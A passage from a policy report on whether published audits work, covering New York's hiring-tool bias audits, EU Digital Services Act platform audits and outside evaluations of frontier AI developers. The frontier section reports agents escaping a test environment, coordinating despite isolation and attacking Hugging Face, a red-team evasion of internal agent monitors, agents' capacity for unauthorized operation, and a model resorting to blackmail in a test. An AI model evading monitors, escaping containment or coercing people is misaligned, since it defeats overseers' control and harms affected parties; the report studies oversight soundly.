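Publication puts pressure on companies with bad results only if outsiders can tell that a result is missing. In the theory of unraveling, buyers assume the worst of a silent seller because they know it has something to disclose, but job applicants in New York don't know whether an employer that publishes no audit results has any to disclose.

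Suppose that 20 of 100 employers use a tool the law covers. Ten have good ratios and publish them, and ten have bad ratios and don't. Applicants see 90 employers that have published nothing, only ten of which are hiding a bad result. An applicant who avoided all 90 would mostly be avoiding employers that had done nothing wrong. But if the city published a list of the 20 employers with covered tools, applicants could see which ten had published nothing and reasonably avoid them.

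Without such a list, publishing can be worse for an employer than staying silent. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.78 looks bad next to one with no audit, even if the second employer's tool has a ratio of 0.6, so the duty to publish puts the most pressure on employers that obey it.

Some companies published audits that the law didn't require. Five of the first 19 audits that researchers found came from software vendors, which the law doesn't cover. Vendors can use good results to sell their software. One employer posted an audit but added a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. These voluntary audits give outsiders more information, but they make it harder to estimate how many employers think the law applies to them.

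### What auditors experienced

The auditors in the study by Groves and colleagues often struggled to get the data they needed. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the software vendor often holds the data and has no obligation to cooperate. Some vendors worried about revealing trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also made data harder to get. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process and said that getting enough data required an aggressive approach.

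Employers' records could be poor too. Some employers had no data on race or sex and wrongly concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. The rules forbid auditors from guessing an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors inferred it from names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the US population.

Auditors also had wide discretion over which records to use. One said, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this. The interviews don't show how often others did. A reader who sees only the final ratio can't tell whether the auditor selected the records fairly.

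It was also unclear who counted as an independent auditor. The law excludes anyone with a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the city doesn't license auditors. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, on the grounds that it was independent enough. Many auditors already had a relationship with their clients, and some also sold advice on managing data or complying with other laws. Two auditors said this advisory work paid better than the audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

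The advice may have done some good. Several auditors thought the law had persuaded clients to pay more attention to how they used AI, and one said that employees had become more willing to question it. Clients who got a bad result sometimes insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, but eventually accepted it. An audit can therefore lead an employer to examine its tool even if the public never sees the report. However, Groves and colleagues didn't measure whether the tools became fairer, and the auditors they spoke to benefit from the market the law created.

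### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who don't know that a tool was used to assess them have no reason to complain. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department received two complaints in two years. When state auditors tested its complaint line, staff directed only three of 12 calls correctly.

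Auditors for the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors checked the same number and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective".

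According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. The students had much the same problem. A publication rule can help a regulator find bad results, but the regulator still needs the power to ask companies that disclose nothing what AI they use.

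The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law was still in effect in August 2026. In *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026*, the City Council also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. If enforcement improves, the number of published audits should rise. The average level of reported bias may rise too, because employers with bad results will find it harder to withhold them. That increase would be a sign that the law was working better rather than that hiring tools had become worse.

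### Making a missing report visible

Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that produces a score or ranking of applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to post reports in a standard format in one public place. A central archive would also preserve earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results and made it hard to see whether a tool had improved.

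A publication rule for frontier AI would start with an advantage, because outsiders already know most of the companies that build such models, and journalists would notice if one of them published no audit. But a developer could still decide that the rule did not cover a particular model, perhaps because only its own staff used it or because it was a minor update. Outsiders might not know the model existed, and the developer would look compliant because of its other reports.

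Legislators could reduce this problem by basing coverage on facts a regulator can check, such as the computing power used to train a model, instead of the developer's view of the model's importance. They could also require every developer to file a yearly list of its models with the regulator and explain why any were not audited. The regulator could keep the details of unreleased models confidential but publish how many models each developer had excluded and why. A developer could still lie on the form, but making a false statement to a regulator is riskier than publishing nothing.

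## Audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Each must commission an independent audit every year and publish the report. The European Commission lists these services by name, so anyone can look up which ones must be audited, whereas New Yorkers can't tell which employers must have a bias audit. For its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG found 23 reports from late 2025 and could identify two listed platforms, Temu and XNXX, that had not published one.

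Like the audits that Illinois will require of AI developers, these are compliance audits. The platform chooses and pays the auditor.

### From the auditor's report to the public version

Article 37 of the Act requires auditors to check whether a platform meets its legal duties, such as acting on reports of illegal content, explaining its decisions to users and assessing the risks its service poses to society. They also check whether the platform follows any official codes of conduct it has signed. Zornetta (2026) explains the safeguards in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. A platform must give its auditor access to data, premises and staff. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it certain other services in the previous 12 months.

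The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how to conduct the audits. For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of certainty, and must explain any failure to reach a conclusion. But the regulation mostly lets auditors decide what counts as compliance.

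If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to write an audit implementation report explaining how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and proposes another way to comply. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to send its reports to the Commission and a national regulator without undue delay. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove sensitive information from the public versions.

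The social network X received its first audit report on 27 August 2024. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed a month later. On 26 November, Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024) covered the first publication deadline, which applied to 19 services.

The three months give a platform time to fix a problem before the public learns of it. The finding still becomes public after a fix, whereas under the PCAOB's rule an accounting firm can keep a finding private by fixing the problem. Findings can be more than a year old when published. According to Google (2025), its second audits covered the year from June 2024 and ended in August 2025, so a failure that occurred in June 2024 might not become public until November 2025.

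### What the first two rounds found

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a small specialist firm.

In Zornetta's table of first-round results, platforms complied with 1,063 obligations in total, partly complied with 93 and didn't comply with 39. Auditors reached no conclusion on another 110, in 53 cases because the Commission was investigating the platform and in 57 because the auditors lacked evidence.

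KPMG's count is much less favourable, classifying 11 percent of first-round conclusions as negative, compared with about 3 percent in Zornetta's table. The difference probably comes from EY's "except for" findings, which Zornetta appears to treat as partial compliance and KPMG as failures. Zornetta's table shows no failures at 11 services, seven of them audited by EY, while KPMG says only Wikipedia had none. Zornetta's figures contain at least one inconsistency, since a second table marks the clothing retailer Zalando as non-compliant on an obligation. Ordinary readers have little chance of comparing platforms if two specialists can read the same reports so differently.

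The second round looked better overall, but not on every obligation. The table gives KPMG's figures for the share of conclusions that were negative.

| Obligation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| All obligations | 11% | 6% |
| Explaining restrictions to users (17.1) | 26% | 5% |
| Avoiding manipulative design (25.1) | 26% | 5% |
| Publishing figures on content moderation (15.1) | 31% | 22% |
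| Giving priority to reports from approved experts (22.1) | 0% | 23% |
| Telling people the outcome of their reports (16.5) | 15% | 43% |

In the second round, 19 of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion, because one negative conclusion is enough to produce one. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion.

The overall fall from 11 to 6 percent doesn't prove that platforms improved, though they may have. Four of the 23 services had never been audited before. KPMG's percentages also leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the total looks better when an auditor declines to judge a difficult obligation. In Zornetta's count, X accounted for nine of the 39 failures in the first round. In the second round, X had a new auditor, which reported no failures and declined to judge ten obligations.

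Wikipedia's share of negative conclusions instead rose from zero to the highest of any platform. Its second-round auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that verdict to every obligation in the article, which may have exaggerated the change. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it is not a neutral observer.

### One obligation from test to reply

Under Article 21 of the Act, users can take a dispute over a platform's moderation decision to an independent body, and the platform must make this option clear to them. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X's new auditor, BDO, listed this obligation (21.1) among 14 that had not come up during the audit period. BDO therefore looked only at the design of X's procedures and didn't test whether they worked.

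BDO's conclusion was "positive with comments". X (2025) replied that BDO had recommended no measures because X had procedures in place. X and BDO agreed that a procedure existed, but readers still didn't know whether users could find out about the independent bodies.

BDO could have checked this without waiting for a dispute, for example by reading the messages X sends when it removes a post. KPMG reports that auditors of other platforms found that many such messages lacked the required information.

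EY's audit of Facebook's figures on content moderation was more informative. EY found that Facebook had not reported when it stopped users from earning money from their posts, and had not broken down its moderation of businesses' content by type of violation. Meta (2024), which owns Facebook, replied that it was working on solutions. It had dealt with two other findings, on its advertising library and its dating service, by April 2024. EY didn't report until August, so publication can't have prompted those two fixes, though the prospect of an audit may have.

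### How auditors limited their conclusions

An auditor has to decide what a vague legal word such as "timely" means before checking whether a platform complied. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY left this decision to Meta. EY's contract with Meta said EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours, so Facebook could pass by meeting a deadline Meta had chosen.

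Google (2025) also lists legal interpretations and benchmarks among its own responsibilities, and BDO assigns them to X. Holznagel objects that such audits measure compliance with the platform's reading of the law rather than with the law itself. For instance, platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version of this feed didn't stay switched on, but EY didn't mention the problem.

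Publishing the benchmarks was still useful. Outsiders learned about the 72-hour benchmark and learned that Facebook waited for seven violations in a year before suspending a user for a day. They can now argue that those standards are too lenient.

The auditors also added disclaimers. EY examined parts of YouTube's algorithms but expressed no opinion on their "design, operation, and monitoring", because it said algorithms may be biased or not work as intended. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. Holznagel points out that auditors should examine an algorithm precisely because it may not work as intended. EY instead concentrated on how YouTube had assessed its risks, and gave little sign of assessing them itself.

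The largest gaps in the audits were in subjects the Commission was already investigating. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. EY gave as its reason that the Commission might have contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip an obligation for this reason. EY also said Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access does not explain EY's missing conclusions.

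FTI, by contrast, covered subjects under investigation in its report on X, published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). It said it had seen no evidence that X had assessed its risks "in a robust and effective way", and it tested how easy X's terms of service were to read. But FTI was not consistently stricter than other auditors. It concluded that X gave researchers adequate access to data, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view. It also defined reasonable assurance loosely, as a level of comfort considered adequate "given the likely benefits achieved".

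### Publication, auditing standards and liability

The DSA introduced audits and publication together, so nobody can compare these reports with earlier unpublished ones. But X's two audits are useful to compare because the same publication rule applied to both.

| X's obligations | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or positive with comments | 72 | 51 |
| Negative | 9 | 0 |
| No conclusion because of an investigation | 0 | 10 |
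| No conclusion for lack of evidence | 2 | 0 |
| Only the design of procedures assessed | not counted separately | 14 |

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it couldn't judge the ten obligations under investigation. KPMG notes that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

Auditing standards, unlike the publication rule, might explain why FTI judged obligations under investigation and BDO didn't. BDO followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking non-financial information, as most auditors had in the first round. FTI used standards for auditing information systems. In the consultation on the delegated regulation, large accounting firms had warned that letting auditors write their own criteria would make reports harder to compare and could threaten auditors' independence. An auditor that must give reasonable assurance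 without an agreed test of compliance has good reason to rely on the client's definitions and avoid contested subjects.

X's choice of auditor may matter more than the standard. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X replaced its auditor, FTI, instead of acting on the firm's recommendations. X did reply formally to FTI's report, and it may have had other reasons for changing firms. But the switch resembles those of the US accounting firms that changed reviewers after bad peer reviews. Publication could have given X an extra reason to want a milder report, though X would also have worried about the Commission, which receives the reports whether or not they are published.

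For the same reason, publication probably isn't the main cause of the withheld conclusions. If an auditor approves something the Commission later condemns, the Commission can see the mistake even in a confidential report. Publication makes the mistake more embarrassing and could increase the risk of a lawsuit.

Some of the disclaimers make sense only because outsiders can read the reports. The law requires X to publish its audit report, but its auditor, BDO, states that the report is solely for X, the Commission and the national regulator, that nobody else should use it, and that BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone but X.

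FTI did not attach proof of its qualifications to its public report on X "due to the potential for unlimited distribution", but offered to share it confidentially on request. The public version also leaves the names of FTI's staff blank. Neither omission concerns FTI's findings about X. Only officials can compare the public versions of platforms' reports with the full ones, so readers can't check whether platforms have removed anything more important.

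### Who has used the reports

Regulators can take audit results into account when they supervise platforms, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but it is unclear how much they do. In November 2025, the Commission and national regulators published a joint report that, according to UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, identifies the most important risks on large platforms and ways to reduce them. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the joint report merely recapped what companies and outside groups had already said about the published risk assessments and audits. The recap is at least evidence that officials read those assessments and audits.

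KPMG links 15 of the Commission's investigations to the Commission's own requests for information, not to audits. Two ended with binding commitments from platforms, and one ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine for X. The Commission had found, among other things, that X's public ad library lacked essential data and was hard to access. The library was one of the subjects on which BDO had withheld a conclusion in its report, published shortly before the fine.

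Researchers have made more visible use of the reports. Besides the studies by Zornetta and Holznagel, DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used the reports to compare how social media platforms let influencers declare paid posts. The news site Euractiv also used them for a scorecard of the first-round results, published in December 2024, about a week after the reports came out. Platforms' audits covered different periods, which makes comparisons unreliable and was a problem for both the scorecard and Zornetta's study.

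The third round of audits is due in late November 2026 if platforms keep to the same timetable. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes new guidelines on protecting children, codes of conduct and rules on researchers' access to data, all of which give auditors more to check. The number of negative conclusions could therefore rise even if platforms' compliance doesn't get worse.

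### What an AI rule could change

If the auditor in the first DSA audit of ChatGPT's search function follows the accounting firms' practice, it will probably examine how OpenAI assessed the product's risks but give no opinion on the algorithm's design or operation. The audit would then exclude the part of an AI product that most readers want to know about. OpenAI could, however, choose a more technical firm. A separate European code covers general-purpose AI models.

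An AI publication rule could require auditors to say whether a developer's own benchmarks satisfy the law. If a developer promised to fix serious flaws "promptly" and defined that as six months, the auditor would have to defend or reject that definition publicly.

Legislators could also bar auditors from using a regulator's ongoing investigation as a reason to skip a subject. If early publication might harm the investigation, the auditor could send its conclusion to the regulator at once and publish it when the investigation ends. In the meantime, the public report could list each missing conclusion and the reason for it, and anyone comparing developers could count missing conclusions separately from passes.

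## Frontier AI today: outside test results published by agreement

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can choose its auditor but must publish the audit. A frontier developer that invites outsiders to test a model usually has no duty to publish the results, so its contract with the evaluator determines what the public learns. These contracts are the closest available evidence of how frontier developers and evaluators behave when findings may become public. They can't show what a publication rule would do, because every developer involved chose to take part.

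### From contract to published report

An outside evaluation starts with an agreement on which questions the evaluator may investigate, what it may see and what it may publish. The agreement may also give the evaluator legal protection, which independent testers of AI models often lack. After the tests, the evaluator usually gives the developer a private report or a draft. The developer checks it for factual errors and asks for cuts, and the two may exchange several more drafts. Then either the evaluator publishes its own report, or the developer includes the findings in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

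An evaluator can also tell readers whether the redactions matter, which readers of the European platform audits are not told. METR (2025) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Both documents went through several revisions. METR concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

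Publication terms differ between evaluators, and even between contracts with the same evaluator. METR published one report in 2026 without needing the developers' approval, and another from which the developer could remove almost anything that wasn't already public. OpenAI's terms also vary by evaluator. It can redact Apollo Research's findings only on limited grounds, and it bars Transluce from publishing results about internal models.

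The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models by agreement with developers. It is less clear what they may publish without a developer's consent. Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they need access, and a developer that disliked a published report could refuse the next request. In the United States, information that developers provide voluntarily may also stay confidential under the exemption that protected INPO's reports on nuclear plants.

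### What on-site access changes

Most outside evaluators have tested frontier models remotely, by sending prompts through an online interface and studying the answers. In an embedded assessment, they typically work in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, argues that some risks are hard to assess any other way. Developers increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to write code and run experiments. Whether a developer would notice an agent misbehaving depends on the developer's monitoring software and on how staff respond to its alarms, and remote testers can't observe either one.

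On-site evaluators can test the systems, question the staff, read the records and compare what they learn. They may hear an engineer describe a practice that differs from the written procedure, or learn from a log that nobody reviewed an alarm. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because evaluators can use a company laptop in a supervised room instead of remote login details that an attacker might steal.

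On-site access complicates publication because evaluators learn many things they can't reveal. They may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and staff may confide worries that they haven't raised with management. Developers can respond by banning copies, checking notes before evaluators take them out of the building, and making evaluators wait before joining a competitor. But a developer that controls evaluators' notes also has some control over the evidence for their report. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see.

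Sharing documents also creates legal risks. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that lets an evaluator read its incident reports or board minutes may likewise have to produce them in a lawsuit, even if the evaluator publishes nothing. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but can't override a court order.

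### Three engagements in 2026

METR took part in three large engagements in 2026, each on different terms.

| | Anthropic's monitoring | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time | Three weeks on site | A study of all four, published in May | Six days on site in July and August |
| Access | Some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents | Internal models, questionnaires and other non-public information | Agents' messages and transcripts, and talks with nine researchers |
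| Developer's control | Redaction of sensitive information | Approval of non-public evidence, but not of the report | Redaction of anything non-public except the general scope and terms |

The visit to Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A METR employee spent three weeks playing a misbehaving AI model, trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the employee needed only modest effort to evade the existing monitors. METR added that monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes, and that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors as the employee did.

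Anthropic fixed one of the flaws less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act. The engagement was a one-off with only tentative plans for a follow-up, so Anthropic could have declined the follow-up without breaking a commitment.

METR used the findings from Anthropic in its Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents inside the four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered its detailed questionnaire about the models' abilities, their use inside the company and how staff monitored them. Because every developer had to answer the same questions, none could limit the study to its own strengths, although each could still give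 incomplete answers.

According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement, METR gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no right to approve its conclusions. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small unauthorized operation, but couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

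Under this arrangement, a developer can protect a trade secret without changing the conclusion, but readers have to take more of that conclusion on trust. METR removed some supporting material without marking each omission, so readers can't tell which of its arguments are missing evidence. Reporting on four companies together also spares each of them some embarrassment. For example, METR's progress report describes the companies' monitoring as variable in quality but doesn't identify whose was worst.

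### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

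OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. These covered what the agents did, how they worked together, what reasoning they gave and whether they hid their actions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour had arisen in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. They also left out a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems.

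This was much narrower than the investigation METR thought such incidents needed. The day before the visit began, METR had published a post on how outsiders should investigate them. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR also accepted that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner, so the difference between its proposal and OpenAI's terms doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid particular findings.

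The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

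If the visit had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have left with less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used. METR significantly revised its report after each of the two return visits. Extra time and data can matter as much as the right to publish, because even an evaluator with full editorial control can publish only what it has had the time and data to find.

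Six days was not enough time to read the transcripts, many of which were very long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

OpenAI could cut any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. For example, it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR and OpenAI also worked out wording to describe the cuts. According to the report's first page, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

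That statement gives readers some protection, since METR could have refused to make it. But OpenAI had the right to redact almost every new finding, which could have left METR able to report little more than that it had investigated OpenAI and on what terms.

### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure for an embedded assessment. At every level, they assume the developer receives the full findings.

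| Level | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement | Who was reviewed, when and for what purpose | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
| A summary | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report | All of this, plus methods, evidence and unresolved questions | More work, and a greater risk of exposing secrets |

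They expect developers to become less willing to take part as disclosure increases, partly because a developer's reputation could suffer if evaluators found that a safeguard it had praised in public didn't work. They also worry that careful developers that invite scrutiny will take on legal and reputational risks that less careful ones avoid by refusing it. New York employers faced the same problem with bias audits.

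Charnock and colleagues offer no data on how many developers would refuse at each level, but the 2026 engagements suggest that developers object less to long reports than to losing control of their secrets. OpenAI accepted a long report on one of its most embarrassing incidents, but kept the right to cut almost anything from it. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave up the right to approve the text, but could withhold their non-public evidence. These contracts are a small sample, all from one evaluator.

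Developers and evaluators can disagree a lot about even a short summary. Suppose an agent gets past a safeguard but does no damage because an engineer happens to notice. The developer may want to leave this out because nothing went wrong, while the evaluator may consider it the most important finding. The incident would be easier to include in a detailed report, which could explain why nobody was harmed.

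### The right to block a report

A contract could also contain an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the review's purpose and dates are made public. Charnock and colleagues discuss this as a way to attract reluctant developers. Its drawback is that developers are most likely to block the worst reports.

The notice limits what a developer can gain from blocking a report. If ten developers agree to publish detailed reports and three use the exit clause after bad reviews, the public sees seven reports and three bare notices, and can guess what the notices mean. A developer that expected customers to treat silence as failure, as in the worked model, would gain little from the clause and so have little extra reason to invite evaluators.

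But readers can't draw that conclusion if many developers routinely publish bare notices. If another 30 companies had agreed from the start to disclose only that a review took place, the three blocked reports would be much harder to spot. To preserve the warning, a developer would have to state in the notice that it had blocked the findings. This would hurt some innocent developers, such as one that blocked a favourable report to protect a trade secret.

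Charnock and colleagues recommend going further than the contracts of 2026 by guaranteeing that developers can't block findings. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Developers would publish which recommendations they accepted, when they would carry them out and why they rejected any others.

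Evaluators who stayed at the company continuously would write the quarterly reports. Developers would find it harder to time reviews for when their systems looked best, and the same evaluators could check whether earlier repairs still worked. Each report would also be more routine. However, a flaw found at the start of a quarter could remain private for three months or more, so urgent findings would need a faster route to disclosure.

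Charnock and colleagues suggest sending serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if that person doesn't act, and eventually to a government body in the worst cases. They concede that developers may refuse the last step while assessments remain voluntary.

### What developers may cut

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators a continuing presence at the company. They would have desks, company laptops, access similar to its own risk staff's and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access.

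Critics interviewed for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* doubted that such limits would work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said that a developer that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

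Chiodo's objection goes too far if it rules out all redaction, since an unredacted report could give attackers a working method. Edwards's objection is harder to answer because almost any detail of how a developer trains or monitors its models could be commercially sensitive. In the report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts and removed information about how the main model was trained and used. Amodei's terms would probably have allowed those cuts.

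Amodei's terms limit a developer's reasons for cutting a passage. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has set minimum conditions that deal more with the evaluator's independence from the developer. As Charnock and colleagues describe the conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payment that depends on the result.

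Both sets of conditions would leave room for dispute, since an evaluator might consider a passage essential that the developer considers a trade secret. Under the GovAI proposal, the evaluator could then tell readers that the published report omits something material. A publication rule could also let a third party, such as a regulator, read the passage and decide whether it should be published.

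Evaluators can grow too friendly with the people they assess, even if they have editorial control and payment is banned. Chiodo pictured them joining the staff for drinks on Friday nights, and Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building isn't an attractive solution. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having their findings reviewed by colleagues who don't work at the company. Rotation is difficult while so few people are qualified, and each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems.

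### Are developers avoiding bad results?

Outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A developer might restrict a test to avoid bad findings, but it might also be in a hurry to launch or worried about security. In the best-documented change to a test's length, OpenAI extended METR's visit from two days to six.

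Developers might also invite evaluators only when they expect good results. The GovAI paper raises this as a danger of one-off assessments but gives no examples. OpenAI's invitation doesn't fit this pattern, since its agents had just attacked another company. But the incident was already public, so refusing an investigation wouldn't have kept it secret. An invitation to examine an unknown problem would be better evidence of openness, and Anthropic's invitation to METR comes closer to that.

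*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks, which are standardized tests. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, so outsiders rarely have a second result for comparison. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases.

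Where developers and outside testers had both reported a result, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside testers supplied 16.6 percent of them. Reuel and colleagues found that developers report inconsistent sets of tests, which makes it very hard to define what is missing. A developer may have omitted a benchmark because its model did badly, the benchmark was out of date or the developer never ran it. Most of these benchmarks also measure ability rather than danger, so the figures provide little evidence about red-team tests done under contract.

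The evidence is clearer that some developers allow unfavourable findings to be published. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo Research's unfavourable finding about an early version of its model Claude Opus 4. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review. METR's account of how easily its researcher got past Anthropic's monitors is a third example.

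All three cases involve Anthropic, so they may reflect one company's policy rather than the industry's. Apollo's finding was also relatively easy to publish, because it concerned an early version and Anthropic could present the released model as an improvement. The same finding would have been harder to publish if the model had already been on sale and no fix had been available.

Anthropic's openness did draw a backlash. The Claude Opus 4 system card also described one of Anthropic's own tests, in which the model resorted to blackmail in a fictional company, and this dominated the headlines. Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. It evidently didn't deter Anthropic, which later published risk reports reviewed by METR and hosted METR's researcher. Outsiders can't tell whether the reaction led other companies to withhold anything.

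### How access affects what evaluators write

The most direct evidence of changed behaviour comes from METR, an evaluator that acknowledged its work depends on good relations with developers. Its staff worried while preparing the OpenAI report that a harsh account might make companies less willing to invite outside investigators after future incidents. METR said these concerns affected its judgment calls on drafting, editing and redactions. It said it also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

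METR doesn't accept payment for such assessments, although OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. Refusing a fee removes the conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors had, but an evaluator still needs access. One that can't return to a company can no longer test its models, and its supporters may lose interest in funding it.

A publication rule could ease or worsen this pressure, depending on whether testing remains voluntary. If a developer must publish whatever an evaluator writes but can decide whether to invite it back, the evaluator has more reason to soften its language. If the law also guarantees access, as it does for the inspectors of US accounting firms, the developer can't shut the evaluator out over a harsh report. The evaluator could still lose the informal help that METR valued at OpenAI, where nine researchers answered its questions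 during an unusually busy period.

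## Illinois: audit reports published within 30 days

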